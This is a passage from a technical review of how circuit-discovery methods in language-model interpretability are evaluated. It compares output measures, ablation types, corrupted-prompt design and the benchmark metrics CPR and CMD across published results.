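Let $e$ be the activation that an edge carries and $Q_e$ the output distribution when the edge carries it. Attribution patching approximates the effect of ablation with the first two terms of a Taylor series around the clean value:

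$$D(e_{\text{corr}}) \approx D(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \nabla_e D(e_{\text{clean}})$$

where $D(e) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_e)$. On the clean run nothing has changed yet, so $Q_e = P$ and the first term is zero. For the second term, differentiate with respect to the logit of token $y$:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \ell_y} = Q_e(y) - P(y)$$

This is also zero for every token when $Q_e = P$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any activation inside the model is a combination of these derivatives, so it is zero too, and the estimate is zero for every edge, no matter how important the edge is.

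EAP therefore uses task measures such as logit difference, which generally have a nonzero slope on the clean run. Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over prompt pairs, take the absolute value and keep the top $k$ edges. Taking absolute values avoids the problem that ACDC has with negative heads. The estimates are still rough. On Docstring, the line of best fit between estimated and true effects has a slope of 0.53, so EAP overstates a typical effect by a factor of about two.

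The restriction also affects how to read the comparison between EAP and ACDC. Syed and colleagues tested ACDC under both measures but EAP only under the task measure. EAP had the highest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, but ACDC with KL divergence beat it on the third. Running ACDC only with the task measure, to match EAP, would have handicapped it on IOI and greater-than. Using the same measure for every method can be unfair, and giving each method the measure it works best with is often the better test.

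EAP-IG avoids the problem because $Q_e \neq P$ at its blended inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the KL-divergence version EAP-IG-KL and lists two advantages: it needs no task-specific pair of answers, and it optimizes the same quantity that researchers often use to judge the finished circuit. Optimizing that quantity also favours the method in any comparison scored by KL divergence.

### Rounding errors in small KL scores

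The flat minimum has a further consequence. Since the first-order term is zero, the leading term is quadratic. For small logit changes $\Delta\ell_y$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim P}\!\left[\Delta\ell_y\right]$$

Suppose ablating an edge changes only the correct token's logit, by 0.001. The logit difference also changes by 0.001, but if that token has a probability of 0.6, the KL divergence is only about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has a relative rounding error of up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and the textbook formula computes this small value by adding much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, which leaves their rounding errors in the result.

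In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often numerical error makes KL-based circuit scores wrong. They ablated edges one at a time with a widely used circuit library and compared each KL score with a 64-bit calculation from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed from the 64-bit value by more than 10%.

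| Task and model | Precision | Wrong scores | True top 1,000 edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 19.3% | 100% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 45.8% | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 32-bit | 58.8% | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 16-bit (FP16) | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 16-bit (FP16) | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 16-bit (FP16) | 81.1% | 37.5% |

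In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors affect scores below about $10^{-6}$. They change the order of edges that hardly matter but leave the set of the top 1,000 intact. The thresholds that Conmy and colleagues report for their IOI circuits are thousands of times larger, so rounding probably didn't cause the ACDC reversal. In 16-bit arithmetic, which researchers may use when a model is too big for their hardware, the ranking itself can become unreliable. The two 16-bit rows for GPT-2 small show that the share of wrong scores is a poor guide to how badly the ranking is damaged.

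Clamping negative values to zero, the usual advice, hides the symptom and leaves the wrong positive scores in place. Yang and colleagues compute the divergence directly from the logits instead. With $w_y = \log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, they use

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\left(w_y e^{w_y} - e^{w_y} + 1\right)$$

The added terms sum to zero over the vocabulary, so they don't change the total, but every term is non-negative and large terms no longer cancel. This version removed all the wrong scores in 32-bit arithmetic and recovered at least 99.9% of the top 1,000 edges in the 16-bit rows above.

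Rounding may also explain an odd result in the ACDC table. In Conmy and colleagues' formula, HISP takes its gradient on the clean run, as EAP does. With KL divergence, all its scores should therefore be zero, leaving nothing to rank, yet its AUROC on IOI is 0.789. Yang and colleagues note that PyTorch computes this gradient as the difference between two rounded probability vectors, which can be nonzero even when the distributions are identical. HISP could have been ranking components by this rounding error multiplied by the change in their activations. This is a guess, but it is reason enough to put little weight on HISP's KL figures. The reversal between ACDC and subnetwork probing does not depend on them.

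### CPR and CMD

MIB uses logit difference throughout and deals with overshoot by reporting both CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness $f$, and CMD, the area between that curve and 1, where lower is better. Overshoot at a single size is enough to make the two metrics disagree at that size, and they can also disagree over the whole curve. If one method's circuits have $f = 1.3$ at every size up to half the edges and another's have $f = 0.9$, the trapezoidal rule gives CPRs of about 1.22 and 0.92 but CMDs of about 0.22 and 0.07.

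Both scores integrate over the fraction of edges on a linear scale, which gives most of the weight to large circuits. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges cover 80% of the range, while those with less than 1% contribute hardly anything. For example, if $f$ stays near 0 up to half the edges and reaches 1 with all of them, the trapezoidal rule gives a CPR of 0.25, the same value Mueller and colleagues report for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. For that purpose, $f$ at that size is more useful than either score, because neither score depends much on it.

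The two summaries, CPR and CMD, are also computed on different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest signed scores, which favours edges that help the task. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest magnitudes, whether helpful or harmful. The results confirm this. Since $f + |1 - f|$ is never below 1, CPR and CMD for a single set of circuits must sum to at least about 1, but for EAP on IOI with Qwen-2.5 they sum to 0.41.

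With that in mind, these are some of the MIB results for which the choice matters most. All of them use resample ablation.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CMD | CPR | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
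| UGS | 0.03 | 0.97 | – | – |
| NAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.87 |

EAP-IG-inputs, the version from Hanna and colleagues, blends the inputs. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations layer by layer and takes longer. NAP-IG (node attribution patching with integrated gradients) scores individual neurons instead of edges.

On IOI, five methods that are nearly tied on CMD range from 0.97 to 2.30 on CPR. UGS drops the most, which Mueller and colleagues find unsurprising because UGS learns its mask by keeping the circuit's output close to the full model's. Its CPR and CMD on IOI add up to exactly 1.00, as they should for circuits that never exceed the full model's performance. EAP also scores lower than EAP-IG-inputs on CPR, and so does EAP-IG-activations on several tasks. On IOI with Gemma-2, for instance, EAP-IG-activations is slightly better than EAP-IG-inputs on CMD (0.03 against 0.04) but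 worse on CPR (2.07 against 3.20).

The same data contain wider reversals. For IOI with Qwen-2.5, exact edge patching does much worse than EAP on CMD but much better on CPR, 1.21 against 0.26. EAP's 0.26 is slightly below the 0.28 of random circuits, so its highest signed scores were useless for building a circuit, even though its largest magnitudes were fairly informative. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, NAP-IG has the highest CPR of any method, but its CMD is more than twice that of EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues write that node-level circuits do poorly on both metrics, which is true of most columns but not this one. The public test set for this task has only 50 questions, but the result also holds on the private set, where NAP-IG has a CPR of 1.84 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.95.

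A CPR of 2.30 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the model does, so it does not indicate a better explanation than a CPR of 1.

### What speaks for each measure

KL divergence is the safer choice for a search that ablates edges directly, such as ACDC, or trains a mask. It applies to any next-token task without a hand-picked wrong answer, and it penalizes circuits that overshoot or shift probability to a third token. But it also penalizes changes unrelated to the task. A circuit can reproduce the choice between "Mary" and "John" perfectly and still score badly because it has changed the probability of "the". KL scores for individual edges also need care with numerical precision, and a value such as 0.44 is hard to interpret without a baseline.

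Logit difference isolates the contrast between the clean and corrupted prompts. It responds in proportion to small logit changes, so plain EAP can use it, and its sign separates helpful components from harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues chose it for MIB, though they acknowledged that no choice is perfect. They followed the recommendation of Zhang and Nanda, who compared measures for activation patching in 2024. Most of its failures in this section come from maximizing it. Selecting edges by magnitude and scoring circuits by their distance from the model, as CMD does, prevents most of these failures, but the measure still ignores any third token. A quick check of the circuit's most likely output would reveal the failure in circuit 1.

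Probability difference and other task losses are the natural choice when many answers are correct or the output isn't a distribution over tokens. Their results are the hardest to compare across tasks because each task has its own scale.

To judge a published ranking, a reader first needs to know which measures were used for the search and the evaluation, and whether edges were selected by signed score or by magnitude. If a method leads on both KL divergence and CMD, its lead probably doesn't depend on overshoot. If it leads only on CPR or on raw logit difference, the paper has shown only that the method finds components that promote the answer.

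## Choosing the ablation: what replaces the parts left out of a circuit

A faithfulness test replaces every activation outside the circuit, and researchers can choose among several replacements. Changing the ablation procedure can move the score from below 0% to above 100%, even when the circuit, model and output measure stay the same. It can also change which edges belong in the reference circuit.

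### What each ablation removes and keeps

Researchers mostly use five replacements.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the component carries | Nothing |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | Whatever they have in common |
| Noise | The activation from a run with random noise in the key tokens' embeddings | Some of the information in those tokens | The other tokens, and whatever survives the noise |
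| Resample | The activation from a matched corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share |
| Optimal | A constant trained to do as little damage as possible | Whatever varies between prompts | A fixed contribution that suits the task |

On an IOI prompt, GPT-2 small has to compute that a name comes next and then which name it is. Because a name comes next on every IOI prompt, mean, resample and optimal ablation can preserve the first part of this computation while removing the second, whereas zero ablation removes both.

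Mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, separately at each token position, so their replacement still carried information about the position. Resample ablation keeps more information, because the corrupted prompt usually matches the clean one in all but a few tokens. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and use "resample" for substituting an activation from an unrelated prompt on the same task. Because the difference matters for their results, this section calls the unrelated version "random prompt" below.

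### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can hurt the model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing adds misleading information. Either the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one, or later layers receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, report a clear case of what Li and Janson would call spoofing. Their model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they resample-ablated it, accuracy fell to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from another sport and the model answers with that sport.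 A circuit from earlier work also scored 0% under resample ablation and far better under mean ablation. (The researchers who found it wanted to locate where recall happens, and didn't claim to have the full circuit.)

A little algebra separates the two effects. Suppose a component outputs a number $A$ that varies between prompts, and the loss is the squared distance between $A$ and its replacement. The expected losses are

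$$\text{mean: } \mathrm{Var}(A) \qquad \text{zero: } \mathrm{Var}(A) + (\mathbb{E}A)^2 \qquad \text{random prompt: } 2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

All three replacements remove the same information about the current prompt, so anything above $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ is due to spoofing.

The mean is the best constant here only because the loss is so simple. In a real model, later layers are nonlinear and some other constant may do less damage. Li and Janson define optimal ablation as replacement by

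$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is KL divergence in their circuit experiments. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss, because that loss is an average over possible values of $a$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. The guarantee does not cover resample ablation, whose replacement depends on the clean prompt and may still carry useful information about it.

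Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP of GPT-2 small on IOI and measured how much the loss rose.

| Ablation | Loss under optimal ablation, as a share of the loss under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Resample | 88.9% | 1 |
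| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, a better constant does about a third as much damage as mean ablation. The correlations matter more for circuit discovery, because zero and resample ablation agree only loosely on which components are important. A search that keeps the top-scoring components will therefore return different circuits under each.

Optimal ablation also has an advantage on whole circuits. With 1,000 edges on IOI, Li and Janson found circuits with 32% lower KL divergence under optimal ablation than under resample ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than with random prompts. Some of this advantage comes from fitting, since they trained the replacement constants on the task together with the circuit. A constant could make names in general more likely, though it cannot carry information about which name occurs twice.

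Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation is fairer to circuits that researchers found by hand. On IOI, the best circuit of the same size has 29% lower loss than the manual one under optimal ablation. Under each of the other ablations they tested, optimized circuits with fewer edges than the manual circuit have 84–85% lower loss. They think the manual circuit contains roughly the right parts and spoofing makes it look bad. That may be true, but it assumes the manual circuit is about right, which is one of the things a faithfulness score should test.

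Optimal ablation has the practical advantage of not needing a corrupted prompt. Good pairs of clean and corrupted prompts are hard to construct for many behaviours, and free-form text may have no correct answer for the corrupted prompt to change. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes clean-to-clean patching, which also avoids corrupted prompts. It begins with a run on the same prompt, padded to the length of the model's own sampled response.

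### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting the input with noise to replacing its key tokens with similar ones ("The Eiffel Tower" becomes "The Colosseum"), which still leaves an ordinary prompt. They ran the model on the corrupted input, restored one or more components to their clean activations, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned.

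Zhang and Nanda first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, on 145 pairs of prompts. An influential 2022 study by Meng and colleagues had used noise to trace factual recall to MLPs in the early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak in MLP effects with noise, around layer 16, but it was barely visible with token replacement. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

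The two methods also found different heads on IOI. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct answer, token replacement detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate token heads. Noise detected none of the name movers, two of the S-inhibition heads and one of the duplicate token heads. Every detected head belongs to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but both methods missed many of its heads.

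Noise also made one of the duplicate token heads look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. On clean prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first. It is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data, though they call their evidence tentative, and they recommend token replacement instead.

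Noise sometimes gives a flatter peak than token replacement, as it did on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. Li and Janson repeated the factual recall test with a trained constant in place of noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the constant showed almost no effect (1.7%), but noise showed an average of 7.0%. So noise can spread importance over layers that contribute little, as well as produce a peak that other methods don't find.

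### Six choices in one ablation

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list for any circuit test. The table shows how two well-known papers made these choices.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, sparse features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
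| Component | Nodes, edges, or branches (whole paths from input to output) | Nodes | Edges |
| Value | Zero, mean, noise, resample | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specific | All |
| Direction | Ablate clean activations, or restore them in a corrupted run | Ablate | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The entries for Wang and colleagues describe how they evaluated their circuit. They found it by ablating paths rather than nodes. Miller and colleagues compared seven papers on these six choices, and no two matched on all six.

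Ablating or restoring either the circuit or everything else gives four tests. On a clean prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy performance, and ablating everything else should leave it intact. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring performance back, and restoring everything else should not. Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough for the task. But restored activations can also travel along edges outside the circuit, so a circuit may pass when restored and fail when everything outside it is ablated.

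### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation procedure for the IOI circuit. The original score, 87% of the full model's logit difference, came from mean node ablation at specific token positions, with the means computed over about seven prompts per sentence template.

| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
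| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (p = 0.00001 for nodes, not significant for edges) |
| All token positions instead of specific ones | Consistently lower |
| More prompts for computing the mean | Steadily higher |
| The repeated name comes first ("John and Mary ... John") instead of second | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

With edge ablation at specific positions, the median score is well above 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this procedure best matches their hypothesis. Edge ablation also cuts connections that run between circuit heads but aren't part of the circuit, which node ablation leaves intact. A higher score than with node ablation suggests that these connections, on balance, reduced the logit difference.

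Other circuits' scores also depend on how the ablation is done. With edge ablation, the Docstring circuit scores much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Its score drops considerably when the circuit is limited to the positions its discoverers specified, which suggests that other positions also contribute.

These results show that a score of 87% from one paper can't be compared with 95% from another unless the choices behind both scores were the same. They don't show directly that two methods would swap ranks, because each result concerns a single circuit.

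### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Let $M_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $F_i$ the circuit's. Wang and colleagues divided the average of $F_i$ by the average of $M_i$. One could instead compute $F_i/M_i$ for each prompt and average those percentages. The change looks harmless, but it can reverse the order of two circuits, as in this example with two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
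|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit X | 3.6 | 0.1 | 82% | 55% |
| Circuit Y | 2.8 | 0.5 | 73% | 85% |

Circuit X is better on prompt 1 (90% against 70%) and circuit Y is better on prompt 2 (100% against 20%). The mean of ratios counts the prompts equally. The ratio of means can be written as

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i} = \sum_i \frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}\cdot\frac{F_i}{M_i}$$

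so it weights each prompt's percentage by the model's own logit difference. Prompt 1 therefore counts eight times as much as prompt 2. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher score from the mean of ratios, which means that its highest percentages tend to come from prompts where the model's preference for the right name is weak.

The mean of ratios can be badly distorted when $M_i$ is near zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.005 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and a handful of these can determine the average. The ratio of means is safer to use as the main score, but it doesn't show how much a circuit's performance varies between prompts. Under node ablation, the middle half of the IOI circuit's per-prompt scores spans up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit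 that looks faithful on average can be far off on many prompts. Reporting the median and spread of the per-prompt scores alongside the ratio of means would show this variation.

### When the ablation decides which edges are correct

Structural scoring can also depend on the choice of ablation. Comparing edges with a reference circuit requires no ablation, but the ablation used to build the reference can affect which edges it includes.

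Miller and colleagues show this with the Tracr model that computes the proportion of x's so far. It has two layers with one head each, and only four nodes matter: the input, the first MLP, the second layer's head and the output. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the second layer's head, and the program uses it only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so resample ablation replaces the positional information with an identical copy. The output doesn't change, which implies that the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation gives the opposite result because it removes the positional information and the computation fails.

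Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference circuit, but ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it. So no method could get a perfect score by correctly following its own criterion. Miller and colleagues removed the edges that resample ablation doesn't require from the reference circuit, and changed subnetwork probing and HISP to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the reference perfectly, both on this model and on the one that reverses a list.

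Conmy and colleagues kept the reference fixed but changed the ablation used in the search, and the AUROCs they report show the same effect.

| Tracr task | Ablation in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | Resample | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Proportion | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Resample | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

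On the list-reversing task, HISP goes from first to last. Conmy and colleagues knew about the positional problem, and describe randomizing the positional embeddings in the corrupted prompts so that position-only components would matter again. If the resample rows used this randomization, positional information can't fully explain the low scores.

Either reference is valid, and the choice depends on whether finding the positions is part of the task. For IOI, Miller and colleagues likewise recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the model chooses.

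### Zero ablation in the ACDC comparison

Conmy and colleagues also ran their language tasks with zero ablation. These are the edge AUROCs with KL divergence inside the search:

| Task | Ablation | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Resample | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Greater-than | Resample | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Zero | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
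| Docstring | Resample | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Zero | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |

ACDC does worse with zero ablation on all three tasks, but better with it on the Tracr models. A plausible reason is that the researchers who found the three circuits mainly replaced activations with those from other prompts, while the Tracr reference circuits contain the edges that zero ablation requires. In both cases, ACDC scores higher when it uses the ablation that the reference circuit is based on.

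On IOI, HISP seems to overtake both other methods only because their scores fall while its own barely change. This stability is suspicious, because HISP should rank components differently under the two ablations. With resample ablation, it multiplies the gradient by the change in a component's activation between the two prompts. For zero ablation, Conmy and colleagues describe using the clean activation instead of the change. A component with a large activation that hardly changes between prompts would therefore score near zero under resample ablation but could score high under zero ablation. Yet 14 of HISP's 16 AUROCs, counting edges and nodes, are identical to three decimals in both tables. The other two, both on IOI with KL divergence, differ by 0.003.

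Conmy and colleagues don't explain the match. Most likely, both tables contain the same HISP scores, perhaps because the zero-ablation setting never took effect. The small differences on IOI could then come from a repeated run, since HISP's gradient with KL divergence should be only rounding error. This isn't certain, but the possibility makes HISP's lead of 0.792 to 0.539 over ACDC poor evidence that HISP performs better under zero ablation.

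The comparison between ACDC and subnetwork probing doesn't have this problem. With KL divergence, ACDC leads on every task under both ablations. With logit difference on IOI, which already hurts ACDC, subnetwork probing leads under resample ablation (0.707 to 0.589) and ACDC leads under zero ablation (0.447 to 0.393). This reversal is hardly useful, because both zero-ablation scores are below chance.

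Zero ablation isn't always worse for language models. When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by their behaviour in continuing a repeated sequence, all three methods generally found circuits with lower loss with zero ablation. They suggest that it may do more to disable components that hurt performance on the task.

### Matching the search to the evaluation

MIB is the most direct comparison of ablations within one method. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with mean, resample and optimal ablation and scored the circuits by CMD, where lower is better. These are five of the eleven combinations of task and model:

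| Task and model | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | – |

Resample ablation beats mean ablation in all eleven comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.02 or 0.03. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this because their evaluation also uses resample ablation. They add that matched prompts more precisely isolate the difference the task depends on.

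EAP with resample ablation estimates the effect of the same intervention that the evaluation performs, while the other two versions estimate the effects of other interventions. The table is therefore good evidence that the search should use the same ablation as the test. It doesn't show that resample ablation finds more of the model's real mechanism, and by AUROC on the model with a known circuit, the mean-ablation version scores slightly higher. Scoring all three sets of circuits under all three ablations would help show whether resample ablation's advantage comes from matching the test or from finding more of the mechanism.

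The optimal column also isn't a full test of Li and Janson's proposal. They learn the constants and the circuit together, and consider EAP incompatible with optimal ablation because the best constants depend on which edges remain. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues learned the constants first and then passed them to EAP. They report CMD for this version only in the three cases shown.

Li and Janson's comparison of search methods comes closer to a ranking that doesn't depend on the ablation. They compared UGS, their own method, with ACDC, EAP and another mask-learning method on IOI and greater-than, using mean, random-prompt, resample and optimal ablation. In every case, UGS found circuits with lower KL divergence at any given size. With resample ablation on IOI, for example, its 385-edge circuit has a divergence of 0.220, and the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence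 has about twice as many edges. UGS has an advantage under optimal ablation, because ACDC and EAP had to use circuits found with resample ablation. Under the other three, each method searched with the same ablation used to score it, so a mismatch between search and scoring can't explain UGS's lead.

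## Choosing the tasks and the corrupted prompts

UGS stayed ahead of other methods under four ablations, but Li and Janson made the comparison on only two tasks. In MIB, UGS is close to the best method on IOI but well behind plain EAP on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5 (a CMD of 0.20 against 0.07, where lower is better). Rankings depend on the prompts, including the corrupted prompts when resample ablation is used.

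### What the corrupted prompt isolates

Resample ablation removes only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt changes which components the circuit needs. Mueller and colleagues supply eight corrupted versions of every IOI prompt. The table shows five of them for one example. Its clean prompt places Nick and John at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to".

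| Version | Names in order | Repeated name | Its place in the first clause | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nick, John, Nick | Nick | First | John |
| New third name | Nick, John, Bob | None | – | None |
| Random names | Max, Fred, Max | Max | First | Fred |
| Giver swapped | Nick, John, John | John | Second | Nick |
| First clause swapped | John, Nick, Nick | Nick | Second | John |
| Both swapped | John, Nick, John | John | First | Nick |

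Replacing the names with random ones keeps the pattern of repetition the same. A head that signals "the first name is the repeated one" has the same output on both prompts, so ablating it does no damage and the circuit can leave it out. The circuit must still supply the identity of the names. Swapping the giver instead leaves the first clause identical in both prompts, so ablation preserves the names, and the circuit must identify which one occurs twice.

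The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the score, because MIB's faithfulness formula compares the logit of the clean answer with the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The formula compares John with Nick if the giver is swapped, and John with Fred if the names are random. Fred isn't in the clean prompt, so a circuit could score well with random names by promoting both John and Nick without telling them apart. Swapping only the first clause leaves the answer as John, so the logit difference is zero for every circuit and this version is useless for the score. It does help to separate the repeated name from its position, and Mueller and colleagues use it for that in their other track.

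Papers that report results on "IOI" don't all use the same version of the task. Hanna and colleagues change only the third name, as MIB's circuit track does. Conmy and colleagues replace all three names with new ones, so their circuits also have to carry the identities of the two candidates. A method's rank could plausibly differ between the two versions.

MIB's multiple-choice task has a similar pair of corrupted prompts. The clean prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks what color it is, and lists pink as option D. One corrupted version moves pink to C but keeps the same letters, so the circuit must find the correct option. Another keeps the order but replaces the letters with numerals, which makes the answer 4. The correct option is still fourth, so the circuit only needs to read off its label. A method that finds only the label-copying components could do well on the second version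 and badly on the first.

The model must also be able to do the task on the corrupted prompt, unless that prompt is meant to have no answer. Qwen-2.5 answers 73% of the ARC Easy questions correctly, and 66% when numerals replace the letters, but only 26% when random letters do. Activations from that last version hardly represent a competing answer. Llama-3.1 gets 92% on the color questions, but 70% when the noun changes so that the prompt describes a pink banana, and 96% when the banana is yellow. Presumably its knowledge about bananas competes with the prompt. Qwen-2.5 scores 100% on all three, so the same change may bring in an extra mechanism in one model but not the other.

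### MIB's results by task and model

These are the CMD scores for four methods that rank edges by estimated or exact effects, all with resample ablation. The last two rows are calculated from the published table.

| Task | Model | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
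| IOI | Gemma-2 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
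| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Mean | | – | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Median | | – | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Besides falling on IOI between GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, exact edge patching is last of the four on multiple choice, and its AUROC on the model with a known circuit is 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible explanations, fewer prompts and scoring edges one at a time, but these don't settle the matter. EAP, an approximation to exact patching, also scores edges one at a time, so if that were the whole problem, it shouldn't beat exact patching by 0.34 unless its errors happen to help. UGS, which considers many edges together, isn't the top method either. The effect of fewer prompts is easier to test, by running EAP on the same reduced set and checking whether it gets worse too.

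EAP-IG-activations has the lowest CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5, at 0.01 compared with 0.15 for EAP. On ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1 the order reverses, with EAP-IG-activations at 0.37 and EAP at 0.18. Neither the model nor the task format explains the reversal on its own, because the two methods tie on IOI in Llama-3.1 and on ARC Easy in Gemma-2. The cause is unclear, but it doesn't look like sampling noise, because the ARC Challenge scores on MIB's private test set are nearly the same, at 0.38 and 0.19.

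### Counting wins or averaging scores

Whether EAP-IG-activations or EAP ranks higher overall depends on how we combine the 11 columns of MIB's table (the rows above). EAP-IG-activations beats EAP in 5 columns, ties in 3 and loses in 3, but its mean CMD is worse, about 0.095 against 0.075.

Including EAP-IG-inputs widens the disagreement. EAP-IG-activations also beats it, by 4 columns to 3 with 4 ties, so EAP-IG-activations ranks first of the three by head-to-head wins but last by mean.

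Most of this comes from two columns, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG-activations is worse than EAP by 0.19 each time. Without ARC Challenge, the means are almost level (0.067 against 0.065). Without both columns, EAP-IG-activations has the better mean (0.041 against 0.060).

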